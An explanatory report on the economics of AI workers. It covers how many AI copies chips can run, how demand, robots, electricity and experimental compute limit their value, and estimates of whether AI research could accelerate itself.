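A measured σ describes how an economy responded to changes of the size that occurred in the data. The pandemic moved about a third of workers, and studies of capital and labour rely on gradual price changes over years or decades. In the simplified example, data from a fivefold increase in desk work would not reveal the limit that a sixfold increase reaches. Computing is the only input here that grew a thousandfold or more, but it spread to new tasks at the same time, so its history doesn't show what happens when only the quantity changes.

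The evidence for a σ below 1 today is still better than the evidence for a σ above 1. Several studies with different methods find low values for capital and labour, whereas Barnett's high value comes mainly from one unusual event in one country. But a low average can also mislead, because it may hide a small activity that needs almost no hands-on work and could grow to dominate the economy if customers want enough of what it produces. Bontadini and colleagues add that AI may change how firms combine tasks, as Amazon changed retailing, which their estimates can't capture.

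A sevenfold difference between two countries is much closer to past experience than a thousandfold increase, but only while both countries have few copies. If both first multiply their AI workforces a hundredfold, the value of a sevenfold lead depends on σ at a point that no historical data cover. The reply recommends focusing less on today's economy-wide σ and more on where in the production process bottlenecks would appear, and how soon.

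## What do prices, usage and teamwork show about the value of more inference compute?

Companies' spending on AI work gives some idea of what an extra copy is worth. Interpreting it requires a rough estimate of how many copies a given stock of chips can run.

### From chips to copies

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides most of the figures. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.5 million GB200 and GB300 chips. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on requests with 25,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate about 6 billion output tokens a second. That is roughly 1,700 tokens a second per chip, or 150 million a day.

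The number of workers that a thousand chips could supply depends on how many tokens each worker uses. Meta's 85,000 employees each used about a million output tokens a day during one month, assuming the same ratio of input to output. An agent writing 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users will accept, produces the same amount in eight hours. At that rate, a thousand chips could supply 150,000 workers. But some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 25 million tokens from Kimi, and a thousand chips could supply only 6,000 people using that many.

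The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer inputs. All figures except the second column are per thousand chips.

| Input tokens per 1,000 of output | Output tokens per chip per second | Agents running at once | Workers supplied at Meta's average | Workers supplied at Apple's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 5,800 | 165,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| 25,000 | 1,700 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 6,000 |
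| 128,000 | 145 | 4,100 | 12,500 | 500 |

The answers differ by a factor of a thousand. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents with long inputs now dominate commercial traffic, which suggests that the lower rows are more realistic. However, the figure in the bottom row is probably too low, because Epoch AI assumed that the chips process every request from scratch. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, are text that the chips have already processed and kept in memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 supported 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 only 1.4 in the Artificial Analysis benchmark, which NVIDIA ran with the open model DeepSeek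 V4 Pro. The GB300 figure is close to the 50 per chip in the middle row, although the models and speeds differ.

The most capable models need far more hardware than DeepSeek. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 33 to 171 million for frontier models, so each frontier agent takes 11 to 58 times as much hardware. Applying that ratio to the benchmark gives roughly 1,000 to 5,000 frontier agents per thousand GB300 chips. If all 33 to 171 million frontier agents ran day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

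None of these figures measures finished work. Meta's employees were still doing their own jobs while they used a million tokens a day, and a copy that replaced one of them might need many more.

### What buyers would do with more copies

Suppose a software company has 100 hours of urgent repairs worth $200 an hour to it, 300 hours of new features worth $40 an hour, 1,000 hours of testing worth $10 an hour and 10,000 hours of tidying old code worth $1 an hour. If an agent costs $20 an hour, the company buys 400 hours for the repairs and features, paying $8,000 for work worth $32,000. At $8 an hour, it adds the testing and pays $11,200 for work worth $42,000. At 50 cents an hour, it buys all 11,400 hours, paying $5,700 for work worth $52,000.

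The demand curve for copies combines such lists across all buyers. Because each buyer starts with the most valuable tasks, the last hour bought is worth roughly its price. In the example, 28 times as many hours produce about 1.6 times the value, and the seller's revenue rises and then falls.

There is some evidence that organisations would use AI for more tasks if it were cheaper. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. About a fifth said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. New uses also appear as AI work gets cheaper and better. In the same survey, 32% said that their organisation had decided not to buy some software because coding agents could build it in-house. Part of what these organisations spend on AI would otherwise have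 gone to software vendors, so not all of it pays for additional output.

Recent prices and quantities don't trace out a demand curve, because models improved as prices fell. According to Epoch AI's summary of its price research, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. Token use has grown about tenfold a year. We can't tell from these data how much of that growth came from buyers using AI for less valuable tasks as prices fell, and how much came from better models, which added new tasks and made existing ones more valuable. The hourly rent of one type of chip would be a better guide than the price of a token, since the hardware stays the same, but better models can push up the rent too.

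### Signs of shortage and the risk of a glut

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on input length. It put demand at 200 million to 4 billion, based on how heavily engineers at Meta and Apple use AI. These ranges overlap, but demand was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, reports a similar growth rate for total computing capacity, 3.3-fold a year. Any shortage would first affect large models and long agent sessions, because the chips could already handle all the world's traffic with shorter inputs.

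The supply of compute for agents may also grow more slowly from now on. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates that each GB300 chip has eight times the agent capacity of an H200, but that Nvidia's next generation will have only 2.2 times the capacity of the GB300.

There are already signs of rationing. Anthropic has reduced quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. This shows a shortage at current prices, but it is weak evidence of what additional tokens would be worth. Subscribers on a fixed monthly fee pay nothing extra for the next token and may want it for something trivial. Usage by customers who pay by the token is better evidence, because they have a reason to stop when a task isn't worth the cost.

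AI companies' revenue shows that many buyers do pay for AI. Li and Bye report that the annualised revenue of leading developers has recently grown fivefold a year, though such figures scale up a short period's sales to a full year and are often unaudited. If the growth continued, revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware shipped by then would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, even if only 20% of it served paying customers. If buyers spent only $1 trillion, prices would have to fall by roughly 60% to 80%, or some of the chips would sit idle. The $1 trillion figure is an extrapolation, but the comparison shows how a shortage in 2026 could turn into a glut within two years.

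Revenue measures what buyers pay for the current supply. How much they would pay for ten times as much depends on how they respond to lower prices. Suppose the models stay the same and buyers purchase 2% more for each 1% cut in price. Selling ten times the supply would then require cutting the price to about a third of its current level, and revenue would roughly triple. If buyers purchased only 0.5% more for each 1% cut, the price would have to fall to 1% of its current level, and revenue would drop by nine tenths. Today's revenue would be the same in both cases. When copies account for a small share of output, σ in the CES model is nearly the same as this response to price.

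Companies' profits have changed much less than AI revenue. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year earlier. The share attributing at least 5% of earnings to AI and calling its impact significant also stayed at about 6%. Yet the share of large organisations scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40%, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

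Falling marginal value could explain this pattern, but so could competition that forces companies to pass savings on to customers, or the time companies may need to reorganise. The survey also counts organisations rather than dollars, so a company whose gain doubled from 1% to 2% of earnings would not change either percentage. And since buyers keep buying until the last hour is worth only what it costs, that hour adds nothing to profit even in a successful company. Even so, the flat result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most companies get far more from each additional copy than they pay for it.

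### More copies or longer thinking

A company with spare chips can run more copies of an AI model or let each copy reason for longer. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI investment affects the economy, includes both options. In GATE, if a task normally requires a model trained with ten times as much compute as today's, today's model can do it by reasoning for longer, within limits, using 10^m times the usual inference compute. One such copy uses as much compute as ten ordinary copies if m = 1, or a hundred if m = 2.

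Longer thinking can therefore raise s, the share of work that AI does, while extra copies only raise n. A country with more chips might get better work from the same model as well as more of it, and counting copies misses this advantage. It could matter a great deal once ordinary copies have lost most of their marginal value. But GATE assumes this trade-off, so it doesn't show how large the benefit is in practice.

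Chips can also run each copy faster by serving fewer users at once. For every token, they must read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve hundreds of users. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation for a rack of 72 chips, 869 users each get about 770 tokens a second, while 100 users each get about 1,090. Speeding up each copy by 40% therefore reduces the rack's total output by more than 80%. This may still be worthwhile when every step depends on the one before, because extra copies can't speed up such a sequence. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company at the end of 2027 would use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

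### Many copies on one problem

Another option is to give the same problem to several copies and keep the best answer. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems on its first attempt. If every attempt at every problem has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts at each would solve about 89, provided someone can recognise a correct answer. If the model always solves the same 20, ten attempts would still solve 20. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case than ten different people would be, because they share their training and tend to make the same mistakes.

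Copies can also duplicate each other's work. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random, they test about 63 different ideas, and another 100 researchers raise the total to only 87. A shared list would easily prevent this, but it wouldn't help with an idea that no copy thinks of. Larger teams also spend more effort dividing up work and combining the results. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a thousand form almost 500,000. Managers and written plans reduce the number of conversations, but someone still has to check that the parts fit together.

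Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that models of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, omit these limits. A firm with twice as many architects and crews can build the same house twice, but discovering the same idea twice is worth little more than discovering it once. Extra researchers might therefore add little even when laboratories and all other inputs grow with them.

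Standard models allow for some crowding. In GATE, for example, the pace of progress depends on research investment raised to a power, λ. With λ = 0.5, multiplying investment by 100 makes progress 10 times as fast, and multiplying it by a million makes progress 1,000 times as fast, other things equal. Trammell objects that this curve never levels off. For example, he argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds.

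Trammell proposes that progress depends on the scarcer of two things, research effort and "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work. If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still comes, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

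Trammell doesn't claim that this ceiling is low. He expects a large one-time gain when AI takes over research, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He notes that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers might eventually train copies to differ in their thinking more than people do.

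The argument applies best to a single research project. A million copies answering separate customer enquiries hardly need to coordinate, and a country with seven times as many copies could also run more projects at once. But within one project, its extra copies would add little once both countries had more than their tools could coordinate. Trammell says researchers have barely studied where that point lies, and he proposes an experiment to find it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

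## How far do machines, factories and electricity limit AI workers?

Better coordination tools won't help a group of copies that has run out of machines to direct. A copy can write the program for a milling machine or plan a delivery route, but a machine, a vehicle or a person has to do the cutting and the driving. Kording argues in *Intelligence saturation* that a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because they are too far away or too fast for the player's arm to reach in time.

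Roboticists and neuroscientists use the word "effector" for a physical thing that acts on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence reduces waste in how an effector is used, but once no waste is left, more intelligence adds nothing until someone supplies another effector.

### Getting more from the machines already there

Suppose a workshop has ten milling machines. Breakdowns and changeovers limit them to running for 80% of the scheduled hours, they run at 75% of their best speed, and 95% of the parts are good. The workshop therefore makes 57% of what its machines could make in those hours (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95). Ten AI workers take over the scheduling, predict breakdowns and tune the cutting programs, which raises the three figures to 90%, 95% and 99%. Output rises by 48% without any new machines.

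Perfect operation would raise output by 75% over the original level. Ninety more copies, however good, could add only what remains of that gain. The average gain per copy would then fall from 4.8% of the original output to at most 0.75%.

Improvements of this kind can arrive within days, because they need only software and access to the machines. The workshop may gain more by running during the hours when it is now closed, but a night shift needs people or robots to load the machines. After that, the workshop needs more machines, which someone has to build, deliver and install. More AI workers can shorten the design work and paperwork for these machines, but not physical steps such as the cooling of a casting.

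Official statistics suggest that factories in both the United States and China ran at roughly three quarters of capacity in 2024, so existing plants could make about a third more. But much of the unused capacity is idle for lack of orders. In those cases, machines don't limit output, and better scheduling won't sell more goods. Machine capacity matters most when customers, or a government in an emergency, want more than existing plants can make.

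### Intelligence saturation

Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, built this idea into a model of a whole economy in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They wanted to identify the assumptions that separate computer scientists who expect explosive growth from economists who expect a modest boost.

The model economy has two sectors. The intelligence sector covers all work that people can do virtually, and the physical sector covers work that needs a person or machine to be physically present. Surgery, courtroom advocacy and classroom teaching count as physical, although they require a lot of thought. Each sector combines its own kind of capital with human labour, and workers move freely to whichever sector pays more. The CES formula used earlier combines the two sectors' products into final output, with weight τ on the physical sector and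 1 − τ on the intelligence sector.

Kording and Marinescu assume that the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Output therefore has a ceiling if AI capital grows without limit while the physical sector stays fixed. They call this intelligence saturation.

The table shows what Kording and Marinescu's baseline values imply once AI does all the intelligence work and every person has moved to the physical sector, after which only the amount of AI changes. The last column replaces the 0.6 with 1.33, the value they use for an economy where the sectors are substitutes. Output is a multiple of its level at the start of each column.

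| Amount of AI | Output, σ = 0.6 | Output, σ = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 2.9 | 52 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.6, increasing AI a hundredfold nearly triples output, and any further increase in AI adds at most another 10%. Doubling physical capital at that point would add 47%. If the sectors are substitutes, output doesn't level off, because customers accept more and more virtual products in place of physical ones.

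In Kording and Marinescu's model, wages depend on whether AI spreads to new tasks or only becomes more plentiful. The baseline holds the amount of AI fixed and lets it take over a growing share of intelligence tasks. Wages first rise because AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then fall as displaced workers crowd into physical jobs and share a fixed stock of machines. When AI capital also doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off. If the sectors are substitutable, output is higher, but wages fall before automation is complete, with unlimited growth afterwards.

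Kording and Marinescu had no direct measurement of σ between the sectors. They took 0.6 from the middle of Oberfield and Raval's range for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligent one. The analogy is loose because much factory labour is physical work, such as lifting and fitting things. They also chose τ = 0.2 to illustrate wages that rise and then fall, so the model shows only that this pattern is possible. At τ = 0.35, wages in their model never fall, and the ceiling in the table drops from 3.2 to about 1.9.

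As evidence of saturation, they point out that information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, despite enormous growth in computing power. This is consistent with a low σ, but also with computers being able to do only a small share of the work. They also cite studies in which very high intelligence brings people little extra success. Those studies concern smarter individuals, so they are little evidence of the value of adding workers of the same ability.

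Kording and Marinescu conclude that rapid progress in AI "does not fundamentally alter the overall dynamics of growth". Their model supports only a narrower claim, since it holds the physical side of the economy fixed and output can still triple. How long the physical side stays nearly fixed depends on how fast countries can add machines.

### Robots in the United States and China

Of the physical inputs, industrial robots are the best counted. Most are programmable arms that weld, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, collects sales figures from nearly all their makers. According to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, Chinese factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many.

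The gap in robots already at work is smaller, at about five to one. Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reports 2,027,000 in China at the end of 2024, and Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025) reports 393,700 in the United States. Adding the 2025 installations, without subtracting scrapped robots, gives at most 2.4 million in China and 430,000 in the United States.

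| | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in use, end of 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 |
| Robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | about 38,500 | 9.2 |
| Of these, in the car industry | 78,900 | 13,500 | 5.8 |

The car industry figures come from Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) and IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). China's electronics industry bought the most robots, 96,400, while its metal and machinery firms installed 78,700, up 44% in a year. Chinese suppliers provided 55% of the robots installed in China, so the country still relies on foreign brands for almost half.

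Despite these totals, China has relatively few robots for the size of its workforce. IFR reports 166 robots per 10,000 employees in China, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea, and ranks the United States eighth in the world, ahead of China. But Chinese factories employ far more people, and AI workers could direct their physical work too. China also has plenty of manual work left to automate, so additional robots could be especially useful there.

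Robot counts also leave out most machine tools, furnaces and chemical plants. A broader measure is value added in manufacturing, which is the value of what factories make minus the cost of the inputs they buy. According to the World Bank, China produced a little over a quarter of the world total in 2023 and the United States about a sixth. That ratio of less than two to one is much smaller than the ratio for robots, partly because American factories make more expensive goods. Value added is therefore a poor guide to how much steel or how many drones a country could make.

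Both countries are adding machines far more slowly than the world is adding chips. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, while total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If both rates continued, computing power per robot would triple every year. IFR expects annual robot installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029.

Robot prices have also fallen much more slowly than AI prices. Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Their source dates from 2021, so the 2025 price must be a projection. They estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. At that rate, it would fall by as much in 14 months, in percentage terms, as robot prices did in 30 years.

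### Are robots short of bodies or of brains?

A reader of Kording's essay objected that its argument depends on robots. If robots are limited more by their software than by their motors and joints, then AI that can do all intelligence work should also be able to control robots well, and human workers could no longer rely on the physical sector for jobs.

In 2024, Stanford researchers showed that Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms, could cook and tidy a kitchen when a person guided its arms. The hardware could evidently do more than robots' own software usually achieves.

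In independent testing, the software was far less reliable than a household or a factory needs. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, another Stanford project, competitors submitted programs to control a robot through 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. A simulation can't establish what a physical robot would do, and developers have had most of a year to improve their programs since then.

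A robot can perform well in a demonstration and still be too unreliable for a factory. If it handles one part a minute and succeeds 99% of the time, it fails about five times in an eight-hour shift, and someone has to clear up each failure. Conventional industrial robots avoid most of these failures because engineers arrange the workplace around them, with every part arriving in the same position. Because it depends on this arrangement, a welding robot can't switch to unloading lorries when there is little welding to do.

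Better control software would be very valuable because companies could copy it to many robots. But this gain comes from improving what AI can do, and would be available to any country with the same models. Extra AI workers could help write and test the software, but once it works, the number of robots becomes the limit.

That number is small compared with the manual workforce. Kording and Marinescu put 44% of American employment in manual occupations, which is nearly 70 million people, or about 150 for each industrial robot in the country. At the annual production IFR forecasts for 2029, the whole world would take more than 80 years to build one robot for each of these workers, unless robots that build robots sped up production. A general-purpose robot running day and night could do the work of several people, so fewer robots than workers would be needed, but building enough would still take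 more than a few years.

Kording and Marinescu accept that robots may eventually replace people in physical work on a large scale. They suggest renaming their two sectors the "machine domain" and the "human domain", where the human domain is whatever remains too costly or illegal to automate. The mathematics still works with these labels, but the meaning of the bottleneck changes. AI workers that can control robots well would no longer need people to do physical work for them, but they would still need metal, factory space and power.

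### Electricity for chips and electricity for factories

Data centres need electricity to run AI workers, and factories need it to make what those workers design, so a shortage can limit the number of AI workers or their value.

A single copy uses little electricity compared with heavy industry. The figures given earlier imply that each small agent in the Artificial Analysis benchmark uses about 11 watts and a frontier agent uses roughly 120 to 630 watts, excluding cooling. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run one frontier agent for 22,000 to 117,000 hours. Electricity limits the number of copies because companies want to run millions of them in a few places.

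The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The United States accounted for 45% of this and China for 25%, so American data centres drew about 20 gigawatts on average and Chinese ones about 12. The agency expected world demand from data centres to more than double by 2030. These figures include ordinary websites and storage as well as AI.

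China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses about two thirds of China's electricity and about a quarter of America's, so Chinese industry consumes around six times as much as American industry. China's lead in powered factories is therefore similar in size to the American lead in chips, although some of that power goes to making cement and steel that no AI-designed product will need.

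China is also adding capacity much faster than the United States. Official figures show that it connected more than 400 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2025, while American developers added about 53 gigawatts of large-scale capacity of all kinds, including batteries. Wind and solar plants produce far less than their rated power on average, but even at a sixth of it, the new Chinese plants would supply more than five times the electricity that the country's data centres used in 2024. At the national level, chips are much more likely than electricity to limit the number of copies China can run.

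In the United States, the wait for a grid connection can matter more than the country's total electricity supply. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from less than two years for those completed in 2008. Data centres wait in a separate queue, and Dominion Energy, which serves the large cluster in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the biggest new sites might need up to seven years. Some developers avoid the wait by installing gas generators on site, if they can get the turbines. There is little comparable data on waiting times in China, but its state-owned grid companies can plan power stations and lines together. Their harder problem is moving power from windy and sunny western provinces to factories in the east.

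### Ten gigawatts to divide

Suppose a region's data centres and factories share 10 gigawatts of power and can't get more for several years. Data centres start with 1 gigawatt and factories with 9. The number of AI copies rises in proportion to the data centres' power, and factory production falls in proportion to the power factories give up. The CES formula with s = 1/3 then gives the region's total output, with the starting level set to 1.

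| Data centres (GW) | Factories (GW) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.49 | 1.60 |

At σ = 0.5, output is highest when data centres get 1.9 gigawatts. The first extra gigawatt of copies is worth more than the production it displaces, but if data centres had 3 gigawatts, the last gigawatt would be worth over three times as much in the factories. A government that reserved half the power for data centres to maximise the number of AI workers would end up with a fifth less output than it started with. Extra copies can reduce output here because they take power from the factories they are supposed to direct, whereas at worst they added nothing when the complements were fixed.

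At σ = 2, the best allocation to data centres is 6.9 gigawatts, so the same government would have been too cautious. In either case, a market could divide the power correctly if factories and data centres paid full price for it, because each would bid what the next gigawatt was worth to it. Long contracts, subsidised tariffs and fixed connection rights slow this process.

The choice is less stark for a whole country, because data centres used only about 4% of American electricity in 2024 and about 1% of China's. It is starker in Virginia, where the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that data centres used about a quarter of the state's electricity in 2023.

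More efficient chips would change the best division of power between data centres and factories, but the direction depends on σ. Suppose each gigawatt could run twice as many copies. At σ = 2, the region should increase the data centres' share from 6.9 gigawatts to 8.2. At σ = 0.5, it should cut their share from 1.9 gigawatts to 1.4 and give the difference to the factories, because the smaller share would still run enough copies for the factories' needs.

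## Do experiments limit what AI researchers can discover?

AI companies face a similar choice, because the same chips can run AI researchers or test those researchers' ideas. Experimental compute is the computing power used for these tests. Nobody can yet work out from theory whether a new model design or mix of training data will help, so researchers train one small model with the change and one without, and compare them. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so promising ideas need further tests on larger, more expensive models.

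*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%. If AI researchers propose more experiments than a laboratory has the compute to run, they only lengthen the queue, unless they also reduce the compute each experiment needs or choose better which ones to run.

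### Four companies, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ between researchers and experimental compute. They used 27 yearly observations of headcounts, wages, chip rents and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and σ measures how strongly the companies responded by using more compute per employee.

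With raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58, so researchers and compute replaced each other easily. σ fell to −0.10 when the input was the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers can't make up for a lack of these experiments.

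The same history can imply a high σ or a σ of zero, depending on whether we count compute or experiments the size of a company's largest model. If compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages and the company responds by using 400 times as much per researcher, the implied σ is about 2.6. But if its largest model also takes 400 times as much compute to train as before, an experiment of that size costs 40 times as much relative to wages. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher price, which implies a σ of zero.

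If σ is 2.58, AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips, because additional AI researchers would make up for the missing compute. If σ is zero, progress would soon reach a limit. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, a runaway acceleration on fixed hardware is possible only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone would eventually have caused such an acceleration. They find this condition fairly implausible.

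The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The Epoch AI figure of 90% suggests that experimental compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it. An incorrect ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both estimates would be distorted.

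The first estimate also has problems. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. They also point out that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed σ.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose a more direct method of giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use a cheaper method of asking their managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

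### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably won't stop an acceleration until a late stage. He uses the CES formula with equal weights on researchers and compute, and keeps compute fixed. The table shows the resulting pace of software progress as a multiple of today's.

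| σ | 1,000 times the researchers | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

An earlier Epoch AI post used a σ of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing, which would limit progress to about six times its current pace. Davidson finds any limit below ten times implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He thinks the differences within that range are small at first, though the table already shows a threefold gap with 1,000 times as many researchers.

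One of his reasons is that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. This is a reason to expect a lot from better AI, but not from extra copies of the same AI.

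Another reason is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Davidson answers the possible objection that only experiments near the frontier matter by arguing that the number of those has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.5, because companies also hired many more researchers during those years, who could have partly made up for the missing experiments.

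Davidson also thinks AI researchers would need only one good way around the shortage, such as learning from small experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. But small experiments can mislead. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses algorithms that pay off only at large scale. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which AI researchers confined to small tests might have dropped. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

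Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could have the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, despite limited compute. He describes his note as rough and says further research could change his mind.

A country with more chips also has more compute for experiments, but it doesn't automatically have more laboratories or robots. With seven times the chips, it can run seven times the AI researchers and also give them seven times the compute for experiments. Under the CES formula, it then gets seven times the research effort, apart from any duplicated work. Experimental compute mainly limits a company that adds AI researchers without adding chips. It could also limit a country that uses its extra chips for larger training runs, because each frontier-sized experiment would then take more compute.

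### When would AI research speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could hold AI research back: human researchers (if AI can't do every part of the work), good data, compute for experiments, compute for training, and compute for running the AI researchers. They then ask how useful AI must be in research for progress to keep accelerating if the supply of people and compute stays constant.

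Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. Historically, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that each further tripling of efficiency takes three times as much research effort as the last. For progress to sustain itself, the 7-point gain must therefore make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

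The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, which is a fourfold gain spread over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that AI research has not yet reached the threshold, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

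Both numbers are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But technical workers in another survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures applied to AI companies, the gain would be 2% to 4% per point, and the feedback would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the shortfall at five to ten times. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic, arguing that copying AI systems could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has only thousands, and that this could overcome such frictions.

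According to O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, a more recent evaluation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that progress in capabilities had doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. O'Shei argues that faster engineers put more pressure on hardware and verification. A shortage of experimental compute could explain why progress increased so much less than reported productivity, but staff may also have exaggerated their gains. The public version of the evaluation omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

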